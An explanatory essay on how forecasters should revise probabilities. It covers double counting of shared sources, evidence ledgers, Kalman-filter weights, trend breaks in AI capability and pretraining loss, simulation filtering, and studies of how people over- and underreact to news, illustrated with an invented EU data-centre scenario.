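| Two computers and one intermediary | 0.00 |
| Two computers, but four messages in different combinations | 0.25 |
| Tasks alternate between overlapping and independent messages | 0.02 |
| A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Advice to work out the computers' original estimates | 0.00 |

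The zero in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because the single intermediary's message happened to be the right answer and subjects could copy it. The last three rows are more useful because they show that subjects could do the arithmetic once something drew their attention to the shared source, so they mostly had trouble noticing the overlap.

A forecaster who reads the news has a harder task, because no diagram shows which sources relied on which. Enke and Zimmermann also tested people with real newspaper reports of German growth forecasts. One institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own, and readers again seemed to count that institute's forecast twice.

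Some language models make the same mistake. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints. A note explaining that the reprints were a single source made little difference to phi4, but with the note Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims. Larger and newer models aren't always better. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) varied whether two reports came from separate observations. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one, apparently because GPT-6 Sol relied almost entirely on the sources' track records. A forecaster who uses a model to do the multiplication still needs to specify which reports rest on the same evidence.

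### The evidence ledger

An *evidence ledger* has one entry for each underlying fact, however many reports repeat it. The ledger shows when reports share a source, which is what helped Enke and Zimmermann's subjects. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a ledger for AI forecasting agents. Each entry contains the fact, the outcomes it makes more or less likely, its date, whether it is still active, and a note on its source, such as "three articles, but all cite the same press release". The agent never deletes an entry, but marks it as superseded when later evidence overrides it.

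A human forecaster can add a cause and a ratio. The ledger for the data-centre scenario, which began 2027 at 20%, might look like this at the end of the year:

| Fact | Reports of it | Cause | Ratio, given the entries above | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First preliminary supply contract for 1 GW | 3 articles, 1 press release | Investment | 2 | 33.3% |
| Record on a well-known AI benchmark | 1 company post, 5 articles | AI progress | 1.06 | 34.6% |
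| Grid operator refuses a 1 GW site | 1 letter, 2 articles | Grid | 0.4 | 17.5% |
| Second preliminary supply contract for 1 GW | 1 article | Investment | 1.25 | 20.9% |

The thirteen articles, posts and letters reduce to four entries, and the forecast has moved by less than a point over the year. The table leaves out the passage of time to isolate the effect of combining events.

Each ratio depends on the entries above it, so removing a wrong entry can change the ratios below it. Suppose the first contract was a hoax. Its ratio of 2 is removed, and the second contract's ratio rises from 1.25 to 2, because it was lower only while the first contract was counted. The forecast should then be 17.5%. If the forecaster removes the first ratio but leaves the second at 1.25, the forecast falls too far, to 11.7%.

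Entries can also be too broad. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small language models passages supporting one answer to a question. Splitting one source's text into four records, without changing the words, raised the models' preference for that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. A forecaster who files every piece of grid news under "grid problems" and counts it once similarly gives separate evidence too little weight.

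There is little evidence so far that a ledger improves forecasts. Ye and colleagues tested 12 language models with and without a notebook that carried a ledger from one forecast date to the next. With the notebook, average scores improved for six models and got worse for the other six, though it cut research costs by a median of 24% for the five commercial models. Those ledgers didn't include likelihood ratios, and the test is weak evidence about whether a ledger would help a person following one scenario for six years, who is likely to forget in 2030 where a figure from 2027 came from.

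### When two weak signals are strong together

People also make the opposite mistake. Piccione and Rubinstein (2024), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, ask about a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. The tests are conditionally independent. If a baby tests positive on both, the probability that it has the trait is 98.3%.

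If *s* is the share of newborns with the trait, and *a* and *b* are the probabilities after each positive test alone, then

odds after both = [(1 − s)/s] × [a/(1 − a)] × [b/(1 − b)]

which here is 99 × 2.33 × 0.25, or about 58 to 1. The result is less mysterious in terms of likelihood ratios. Test B leaves the probability at only 20%, but it started at 1%, so the test has multiplied the odds by about 25. Test A multiplies them by 231. Neither test is weak evidence. They look weak because the trait is so rare.

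Piccione and Rubinstein asked students in New York and at the University of East Anglia versions of this question, describing the trait only as very rare. Of the 93 who saw the version with 70% and 20%, 3% gave an answer of at least 91%, which Piccione and Rubinstein counted as correct. In two other versions, 1% did. The most common methods were averaging the two figures, which gives 45%, taking the larger, which gives 70%, and multiplying them, which gives 14%. Only about a fifth gave an answer above 70%, although two positive tests should be more convincing than one. The students' pay didn't depend on their answers and they had no exact base rate, so the survey may overstate how badly people do when they take care. However, the answer also surprised many of Piccione and Rubinstein's colleagues.

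Such a calculation must include the starting probability. In another version, 20% of newborns had the trait. A positive result on test B then left the probability unchanged, so the right answer was 70%.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 1% chance that a single EU site will draw 10 gigawatts by the end of 2032. An operator then buys a plot large enough for such a site, and a manufacturer reports an order for enough gas turbines to power one. Either event alone would raise the forecast to 10%, multiplying the odds by 11. Averaging the two updated forecasts gives 10%. But if the events are conditionally independent, the odds should be 0.0101 × 11 × 11, or 1.22, which is a probability of 55%.

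The land purchase and the order probably aren't independent. A speculative developer with no customers might do both, so the order is less surprising once the land purchase is known. If the order then has a 50% chance of happening if the scenario will come true and a 20% chance if it won't, its likelihood ratio is 2.5 and the forecast is 22%. Averaging gives a forecast that is too low, and multiplying the original ratios gives one that is much too high.

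Double counting is the likelier error when many reports arrive within days of each other, use similar figures and concern one company or deal. It is also likelier when there are too many reports to trace. Most weeks of news about a prominent scenario are like this. The failure to combine is likelier when the scenario starts at a few percent, the signals come months apart from unrelated fields, and each one leaves the probability low enough to dismiss. It is also likelier when the evidence arrives as probabilities, which people tend to average, and not as likelihood ratios. (Misjudging the strength of a single signal is a separate problem.)

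Using other people's forecasts can lead to both errors. Suppose a forecaster and two colleagues all started at 20%, and both colleagues are now at 40%. If the colleagues read the same articles, the forecaster should move to 40%. If each learned something independent of the other, each has multiplied the odds by 2.67, and the combined forecast is 64%. The colleagues' average is 40% in both cases, so the forecaster has to ask what they read. The same applies to an AI assistant's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who counts shared information twice because they treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know.

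## Revising from measured trends and simulation models

Some indicators are numerical. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the largest AI site in the EU draws 375 megawatts on 1 January 2027, so its power draw has to double three times to reach 3 gigawatts. The forecaster expects growth of 27% a year, or 0.35 doublings, but the draw grows by 52% in 2027, or 0.6 doublings. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 3 gigawatts at the end of 2031. If growth fell back to the expected rate after 2027, it would get there in late 2034. The forecaster has to decide how much to revise the estimated trend after one year of data.

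### News as economists use the word

Economists use nowcasting to estimate current growth before the official figures come out. They define *news* as the released figure minus the figure they expected, and change each forecast by the news times a weight. A release that matches expectations doesn't change the forecast, however large the figure is.

Statsmodels' *Forecasting, updating datasets, and the “news”*, a guide to a statistics library, uses the example of US inflation in 2008, measured relative to its long-run average. A simple model forecast 3.08% for the third quarter, but the actual figure was −7.12%, largely because of swings in oil prices. The news is the difference, about −10.2 points, and multiplying it by a weight gives the revision to each later forecast. The weight was 0.675 for the next quarter, 0.456 for the one after and 0.308 for the one after that. Each weight is 0.675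 times the one before, because in this model a shock loses about a third of its effect every quarter. How long a shock lasts therefore matters more to a long-run forecast than how large it is. Four years out, the weight would be 0.002, and even this surprise would move the forecast by only 0.02 points.

Statsmodels separates the effect of new data from the effect of re-estimating the model. A forecaster who adds new data and re-estimates the model on the same day can't tell how much of the revision came from the evidence. *Reading news*, a guide to nowcasting software, tells users to freeze the model and its data before the next release, which also preserves a record of what they expected.

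The weights can also correct for overlap between indicators. In *Reading news*, they depend on how closely each surprise tracks the target and how closely the surprises track one another. Suppose two indicators would each get a weight of 0.5 if used alone, and their surprises have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. Used together, they get a weight of 0.28 each. If both come in one unit higher than expected, the forecast of the target rises by 0.56 rather than 1.

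### How much weight one figure deserves

A *Kalman filter* calculates the weight from two variances. In its simplest form, a quantity drifts by a random amount each period, with variance Q, and each measurement of it contains a random error, with variance R. Let P be the variance of the forecaster's error just before a measurement. If the forecaster moves a fraction w of the way from the prediction to the measurement, the variance becomes

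(1 − w)²P + w²R

which is smallest when w = P/(P + R). At that weight the variance falls to PR/(P + R), and drift then adds Q before the next measurement. After enough periods the fall and the rise cancel out, so

P = PR/(P + R) + Q

Multiplying out gives P² = QP + QR, and the positive solution is

P = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR))/2

The table sets R at 1. Its last column shows how much of a sudden, permanent change the estimate has absorbed after three measurements.

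| Drift variance Q | Prediction variance P | Weight on a new figure | Share of a permanent change absorbed after three figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 94% |
| 10 | 10.92 | 0.92 | over 99% |

In a steady, noisy series, where the variance of the underlying changes (Q) is about a tenth of the variance of the measurement noise (R), a single surprising figure should move the estimate by about a quarter of the surprise. A forecaster who moves the estimate by the full surprise is treating the series as if it had no measurement noise.

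A published confidence interval gives a rough value for R, the measurement error. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is 3.7 doublings wide, which implies a standard deviation of nearly one doubling. If a result is one doubling above expectations, the gap is therefore about the size of a typical measurement error. Q is harder to estimate, because the forecaster has to judge how much the true trend has shifted in the past.

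For the European site, the noise in a year's growth is the part that won't repeat, such as a hall that opened in December instead of January. Giving the year's growth a weight of 0.27 raises the estimated pace from 0.35 doublings a year to 0.42. The site still needs 2.4 doublings in five years, or 0.48 a year. If the forecaster's uncertainty about average growth over those years follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.18, the scenario's probability rises from 20% to 36%. Using the year's growth alone as the estimated pace would raise it to 75%.

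If the site had grown by exactly the expected 27%, the forecast would have fallen from 20% to 16%, because the scenario needed faster growth than the forecaster expected and a year would have passed without it.

### From a rate to a date

Small changes in a growth rate can move a forecast date by years. An AI system that can manage tasks of two and a half hours needs six doublings in task length to manage tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work. Six doublings take three years at six months each and two years at four months each. If a forecaster expects a doubling time of six months and one noisy estimate puts it at four, the estimate implies three doublings a year instead of two. Giving that estimate a weight of 0.27 moves the forecast to 2.27 doublings a year and brings the date forward by about four months, whereas adopting the estimate outright would bring it forward by a year.

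A jump in level changes a forecast date differently from a change in slope. If a measure has been doubling every six months and a new system is one doubling ahead of the trend, the date comes forward by six months, whether the target is six or twelve doublings away, provided progress then continues at the old pace. If the doubling time has instead fallen to four months, the date comes forward by one year for a target six doublings away and by two years for a target twelve doublings away. Distinguishing a jump from a new slope therefore matters more for distant targets.

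Public data often fit a combination of a jump and a steeper trend. In November 2026 METR published a graph of Anthropic's models on a capability index and argued that a single jump could not explain their recent progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data by model family and found that they fit quite well to a jump with the Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep.

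A trend for the whole industry can also obscure what happened at each company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that frontier progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 because OpenAI, which then held the lead, sped up. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and its models took over the frontier. Someone who saw two breaks in the frontier trend might conclude that progress was now four times as fast, although each company had sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training methods later than OpenAI, which would be a reason to expect less further acceleration than if AI systems had begun to speed up their own development.

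### A change of trend or noise

A Kalman filter with a small Q adjusts slowly to a real break, because it treats the first few readings as noise. It can be hard to decide whether to override the filter, as OpenAI's data on pretraining show.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers measure progress at this stage. If a test text contains "I really like chocolate", the model assigns some probability to "chocolate" following "I really like". Developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each token in the text and average the results. They call this average the loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

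OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the losses of the company's models on part of its own codebase that was held back from training. The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model. These correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits a line with one bend to pretraining loss data covering 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

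A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust. In its study of AI progress, Epoch AI therefore tested curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, measured their errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Finally, it checked whether dropping any single observation would change which curve did best.

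On three of four measures, separate lines for earlier models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, predicted best. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up but could not determine the new rate. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best.

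OpenAI's series probably has too few models after February 2026 for such a test, but ordinary scatter is a poor explanation for the fall in loss. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, GPT-4o and o1 had losses of about 0.904, o3 0.902 and GPT-4.5 0.876. The losses of these four models from 2024 and 2025 span 0.028, and the later fall to 0.76 is about five times as large.

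The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, since recent models train more on code and OpenAI tested them on code. Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found that their scores on code, web text and miscellaneous text correlated strongly. This makes the objection less worrying, though OpenAI's training mix may have shifted more than those models' did.

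*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* raises another possibility, that the figures don't correct for OpenAI's change to how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came two years too early to cause the break. But if the newer tokens are longer and so harder to predict, the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the old slope look too flat.

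If the break is real, how long it lasts depends on its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep slope reflects a period of catching up. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim it is definitely true.

OpenAI's explanation is broadly compatible. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. Better training text may also explain part of the acceleration. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and text from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the text made training 12 times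 as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models. Their experiments don't cover 2026 or models close to the size of OpenAI's.

Raschka would like the losses plotted against the computing power used in training instead of against the date. If the 2026 models fell on the same curve as the older ones, the break would reflect higher spending, and a forecaster could ask how long the spending can keep growing. If they fell below the curve, OpenAI would have found better methods.

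Meanwhile the forecaster can work out what each explanation predicts. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. The middle row uses the average fall since GPT-3.5, roughly 0.23 over four years, treating a stall and a catch-up as parts of one longer trend.

| What happens after a loss of 0.76 | Fall per year | Loss six months later | Time to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
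| The trend from 2022 to early 2026 resumes | 0.022 | 0.749 | 2.7 years |
| Progress returns to its average since 2022 | 0.058 | 0.731 | 1 year |
| The trend since February 2026 continues | 0.156 | 0.682 | 5 months |

A forecaster who can't choose between the rows should give each a probability and average their forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. One more model six months later would help a lot to distinguish the last row from the other two, but would help little with the first two, because their predictions differ by less than the earlier scatter. The internal model is some evidence against an immediate return to the old trend, since its loss is even lower than that of OpenAI's latest public model.

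None of these straight lines can continue forever. Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. Near the floor, loss would fall more slowly even if the models kept getting more capable.

Loss is also an incomplete indicator for a scenario about what AI systems can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, argues that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Figures in IT之家 support this. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137.

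Ivanov estimates that among downloadable models, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best models' overall capability, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If that carries over to OpenAI's models, a sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss implies a much smaller acceleration in capability, because lower loss accounts for only part of the progress.

### Filtering simulated futures

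Some forecasters build a simulation with uncertain values for growth rates, costs and delays, and run it many times. They can then revise the forecast by keeping only the runs that match what has happened since. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, does this with its model.

Suppose a model of European data centres produces 1,000 futures, and 200 of them reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2032. At the end of 2028, the largest site already draws 1 gigawatt. Only 40 of the simulated futures have a site that large by then, and 24 of those go on to reach 3 gigawatts. The forecast therefore rises from 20% to 24/40, or 60%.

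This is Bayes' rule again. The observation occurs in 24 of the 200 runs that reach the scenario (12%) and 16 of the 800 that don't (2%), so the likelihood ratio is 6. Using a simulation saves the forecaster from having to estimate those two chances directly. It also accounts for overlap between observations, as long as the model represents what connects them.

The 60% comes from only 40 runs, so chance alone could easily have produced anything from 45% to 75%. Matching more observations leaves even fewer runs. If one run in five matches each of four independent observations, only one or two of the original 1,000 match all four. Running the model 100,000 times would leave about 4,000 matches for the first observation and reduce the sampling error to about one percentage point.

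A forecaster who keeps only the simulation runs that match a measured figure has to decide how close counts as a match. A narrow band leaves few runs, and widening it lets in futures that the measurement has practically ruled out. It is usually better to keep every run and weight it by how probable the measurement would be if that run were true.

More runs can't fix a wrong model. This one gave a 1-gigawatt site by the end of 2028 only a 4% chance. Unlikely things do happen, but the forecaster should also consider that the model might have been wrong about how fast operators can build. Filtering never does this, because it only chooses among futures that the model can produce. (The same 4% would be less worrying for an exact figure, since any narrow band has a low probability. There the forecaster should check how many runs were at least as extreme.)

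A rival model, in which operators can quickly build up to the size of existing grid connections but then wait years for larger ones, shows how much this matters. It also gives the scenario an initial probability of 20%. A 1-gigawatt site appears by the end of 2028 in 200 of its 1,000 runs, and only 50 of those reach 3 gigawatts, so the rival's forecast after the observation is 25%. Since the rival gave the observation a 20% chance and the main model gave it 4%, the odds in favour of the rival rise fivefold.

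| Initial probability that the rival is right | After the observation | Combined forecast for the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 5% | 21% | 53% |
| 10% | 36% | 48% |
| 20% | 56% | 41% |
| 50% | 83% | 31% |

A forecaster who starts with 80% confidence in the main model should end up at 41%, about halfway between 20% and the 60% that filtering alone would give. The observation still raises the scenario's probability in every row, but how much depends heavily on a model the forecaster might never have built.

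As with indicators, the forecaster has to write down the rival model before the surprise. One rival probably won't cover every way the main model could be wrong, so some probability should stay with the catch-all.

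## When people react too much and when too little

Forecasters usually react to news before doing any arithmetic, even when they know how. Research seems to conflict on whether people react too much or too little. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards showed people poker chips drawn from one of two bags and asked how likely each bag was to be the source. They revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. In a 2019 survey of hundreds of similar tests, the economist Daniel Benjamin found that underreaction was by far the most common error. Yet people also seem to overreact. Share prices swing more than news about companies seems to justify, and people who forecast economic figures often give too much weight to the latest one.

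Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, note that the laboratory tests mostly used strong evidence. In the studies from Benjamin's survey that gave people a single signal of this kind, the likelihood ratio was never below 1.5. Much of the news about a scenario for 2032 is weaker evidence than that.

### A middling reaction to everything

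People often know whether a piece of news favours a scenario, but not by how much. Someone with no idea of its strength could only treat it as news of average strength, so they would overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. Augenblick and colleagues argue that people with a rough idea of the strength make the same errors to a lesser degree.

In their model, the strength S of a signal is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign, so ratios of 2 and 0.5 both have a strength of 0.69. A person's estimate of S contains random error. The person knows this, and takes a weighted average of the estimate and the strength they would expect from news in general, using the logarithms of both. On average they then act as if the signal's strength were

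perceived strength = k × S^β

The exponent β is the weight on the person's own estimate. Like the weight in a Kalman filter, it equals V/(V + E), where V is the variance of log strength across signals and E is the variance of the error in the estimate. With no error, β and k both equal 1 and the person follows Bayes' rule. Otherwise β is below 1, and k depends largely on how strong the person expects news to be. Perceived strength equals true strength S when S = k^(1/(1 − β)). People overreact to signals weaker than this and underreact to stronger ones.

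To estimate k and β, Augenblick and colleagues ran an online experiment with 500 people. A computer chose one of two decks at random and showed the participant one card from it. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the reverse proportions. The participant then gave the probability that the computer had chosen each deck. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact proportions hard to work out. The likelihood ratios ranged from 1.02 to 20.

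Almost everyone moved in the right direction. On average, they treated the weakest cards as more than twice their actual strength and the strongest as about two-thirds of theirs. At the best-fit values, k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, people switch from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The table applies these values to a forecast of 20%.

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct forecast | Typical forecast |
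|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.05 | 20.3% | 20.7% |
| 1.06 | 1.11 | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 71.4% | 56.8% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 83.3% | 65.5% |

People would react about the right amount to the invented supply contract, which has a ratio of 2. Their errors on weak signals are easy to overlook because each is less than a percentage point.

The participants in this experiment always started from 50%. In a second experiment, they started from a quarter, a third or a half, and the switch between overreaction and underreaction came at a ratio of about 2.1. Participants also showed *base-rate neglect*, giving the starting probability too little weight. They behaved as if they had multiplied their initial log-odds by 0.94 before adding the evidence. For a forecast of 20% and an event with a ratio of 10, this would give 73.1% instead of 71.4%,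 a much smaller error than the one from misjudging the event's strength. Base-rate neglect appeared only with strong signals. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people may neglect a probability given to them by an experimenter more than one they formed themselves. If so, someone who takes over a colleague's forecast is more likely to give it too little weight.

The card game gave exact proportions, which made it a little like a maths exam, so the third experiment asked 500 basketball fans to forecast games instead. Each fan saw a score, the time remaining and a starting probability of winning, then revised this probability after each of four possessions. The correct answers came from a calculator based on past games. A basket early in the game is weak evidence about who will win, and fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight they deserved. They gave fourth-quarter events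 less than two-thirds of the weight they deserved. As with cards, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, but the fitted values (k = 0.40 and β = 0.41) imply that the switch came at a very different ratio, only about 1.2.

### Betting and option markets

Larger stakes don't seem to remove the pattern. Augenblick and colleagues examined more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events. They also used prices from 1996 to 2018 for options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which imply probabilities for where the index will stand on a given date. Since nobody knows the correct probability at each moment, they compared how much the implied probabilities moved with how much uncertainty fell, two amounts that should be equal on average. They used the time left until the outcome as a proxy for signal strength, because a day's trading is weak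 evidence about the index in four months but strong evidence about the index tomorrow.

In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and mostly too little towards the end. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where it came for the fans in the experiment. Option prices moved back and forth for months while uncertainty hardly fell, and they began to move too little only about ten trading days before the options expired. The fitted line implies that in a four-day period with no fall in uncertainty, the probabilities typically moved as much as if each had risen five or six percentage points and then fallen back.

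The market results are better evidence for the pattern than for its explanation, because base-rate neglect also tends to produce too much movement and prices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Option prices depend on investors' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, though correcting for this barely changed the results.

### Features of the evidence that people neglect

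In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued that people focus on how extreme the evidence looks, which they called its strength, and neglect its weight, which depends on things like sample size. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails by 60 to 40, with both equally likely at the start. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in 17 are equally good evidence that it favours heads, because both contain three more heads than tails. Either result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4, and raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 50% to 77%, but three out of three looks more convincing.

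Augenblick and colleagues similarly found that people reacted less to several cards than to one card that provided as much evidence as all of them together. A forecaster who overreacts to ten minor stories as they arrive could therefore underreact to the same ten in an annual summary.

Cade Massey and George Wu (2005) found that subjects judging whether a process had changed paid too much attention to the latest signals and too little to the system that produced them, including how often it changes. Suppose the latest figures are three times as likely if a trend has broken as if it has not. If breaks happen in 2% of years, the probability of a break is now 5.8%, and if they happen in 20% of years, it is 43%. Someone who looks only at the figures might answer 20% both times, overreacting in the stable case and underreacting in the unstable one.

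For long-run forecasts, the most important neglected feature may be how long a change lasts. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, showed participants a firm's monthly profits and asked some of them to forecast later profits. They varied both the size of the latest surprise and its *persistence*, the share of it that remains a month later. In their model, people with limited attention use a mixture of the true value and a default from past experience:

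perceived value = α × true value + (1 − α) × default

In the forecasting task, α, the amount of attention a feature gets, was 0.8 for the size of the surprise but only 0.4 for its persistence, and the default persistence was 0.9. If the true persistence is 0.5, people will therefore act as if it were 0.74. After a surprise of 100, they will raise next month's forecast by 74 when the correct change is 50. If they apply this persistence consistently, they will raise the forecast for four months ahead by 30 instead of 6. Their change is about 1.5 times the correct one at one month and almost 5 times at four months, because the error compounds.

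The same neglect produces underreaction to changes that last. If the true persistence is 0.98, people will act as if it were 0.93. Two years after the surprise, 62% of it will remain, but they will have expected 18%. In the data-centre example, a six-month pause in permits and a new high-voltage line might make equally large headlines in 2027, but only the line is likely to matter much in 2032.

Bastianello and Imas also found that drawing people's attention to persistence made them less sensitive to the size of the surprise, so reminding people of one feature may make them pay less attention to another. In a later version of the work, *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (2026), they report that neglecting several features at once can lead people to overreact to both weak and strong signals. People therefore seem likely to overreact to a dramatic event with a short-lived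 effect.

### Probabilities and predicted figures

The wording of the question also affects how much people react. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) told 279 participants that a firm was either good or bad. A good firm's monthly share-price growth averaged 100 and a bad firm's averaged 0, with random variation around both. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave the probability that the firm was good. In a separate part of the experiment, they saw the same figure and predicted the next month's growth. The two answers should match, since a 70% chance that the firm is good implies expected growth of 70.

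The next table shows the average revisions, in points, for firms that were equally likely to be good or bad at the start.

| Strength of the signal | Correct revision | Revision of the probability | Revision of the predicted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 6.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Weak | 15.9 | 9.7 | 19.1 |
| Medium | 25.1 | 15.1 | 33.3 |
| Strong | 34.4 | 20.4 | 48.8 |
| Strongest | 44.7 | 25.6 | 39.8 |

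People used different shortcuts for the two questions. When asked for a probability, they left it unchanged 30% of the time. When asked to predict growth, they answered exactly 100 or 0 about a fifth of the time, as if they were certain which kind of firm it was, and repeated the latest figure another 12% of the time. Letting participants see the probability they had just given while they predicted growth left the gap as large as before. The gap almost disappeared when Fan and colleagues asked for the probability that the firm's revenue would rise, which happened every month at good firms and never at bad ones. People then underreacted on both questions.

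The overreaction in the growth predictions came partly from implausible answers. When predictions outside 0 to 100 and revisions in the wrong direction were excluded, the average revision was 24.3 points, close to the correct 23.3.

The first row of the table is an exception to Augenblick and colleagues' finding that people overreact to weak signals. The signals in that row were weak, yet people revised their probabilities too little. The difference may arise because people often did not revise at all, whereas almost everyone in the card experiment did.

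A forecaster working on the data-centre scenario has to estimate both probabilities and figures. Underreaction is the more likely error when estimating the probability of a 3-gigawatt site by the end of 2032. When predicting how much power the largest site will draw next year, the temptation is to overreact by repeating or extending the last figure. If the forecaster then derives the probability from that prediction, the overreaction carries over.

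### Irrelevant details

News stories also contain details that are not evidence. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such details on 379 people in Siena. In the main version, participants received ten clues and had to judge which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Each clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of pointing to the innocent one and a 25% chance of mentioning neither. Participants knew these figures, so they could work out that a clue about neither suspect had a likelihood ratio of 1.

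A second group followed the same story but was told there was no new clue whenever the first group would have seen an irrelevant one. A third group solved the same problem with coloured balls from two urns, where a white ball was uninformative.

| After an uninformative signal | Changed their probability | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant clue in the story | 76% | 14 points |
| White ball | 64% | 10 points |
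| Message that there was no new clue | 62% | 5 points |

When people changed their estimates after irrelevant clues, they tended to move towards 50%, even if earlier clues had pointed clearly to one suspect. Albertazzi and colleagues classified 45% of the people who saw these clues as roughly following Bayes' rule for real evidence but moving back towards 50% after an irrelevant detail. The share was 11% among those who got the message instead. In a simulation based on these results, the median number of signals needed to reach 90% confidence in either suspect rose from 29 to 41.

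In the card experiment, 96% of answers stayed at exactly 50% when the card was uninformative. This doesn't contradict the Siena result, because participants in the card experiment were already at 50%, so a pull toward 50% would not have shown.

A pull towards 50% would make a scenario forecast at 20% seem more likely after the forecaster read a long profile of a data-centre developer, even if the profile contained no real news. But the Siena participants also began close to 50%, so they may have been returning to their starting point. In that case, a forecaster who had moved from 20% to 33.3% after a contract would drift back towards 20%. Either error would discard earlier evidence, and the forecaster can guard against both by writing "no new evidence" in the ledger, as in the version of the study where people changed their probabilities least.

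### Minor news and decisive news

For a steady stream of news, these results suggest shrinking the reaction to minor items and enlarging it for the rare decisive ones.

Suppose the data-centre forecast is at 20% and an energy minister tours a planned site. The forecaster's first instinct is to raise it to 23%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.19. But ministers often tour such sites. The forecaster estimates a 63% chance of a tour in any given month if the scenario will come true and a 60% chance if it will not. The ratio is 1.05, so the forecast should rise to 20.8%. A month without a tour should lower it to 18.8%.

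Making the two-point correction once hardly matters. But suppose ten favourable items arrive during the year, each with a ratio of 1.05 and independent of the others. Together they should raise the forecast to 28.9%. Someone with the typical bias from the card experiment would treat each ratio as 1.09 and finish at 37.8%. If half the items were unfavourable, the errors would roughly cancel, but the forecast would swing too much along the way.

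Suppose the EU lets giant AI sites skip the grid queue. The forecaster earlier wrote down a 10% chance of this happening if the forecast outcome is coming and a 1% chance if it isn't. Those chances imply raising the forecast from 20% to 71.4%, but the forecaster's instinct is to stop at 55% because such a large jump feels reckless. If the two chances still look right, the forecast should move to 71.4%.

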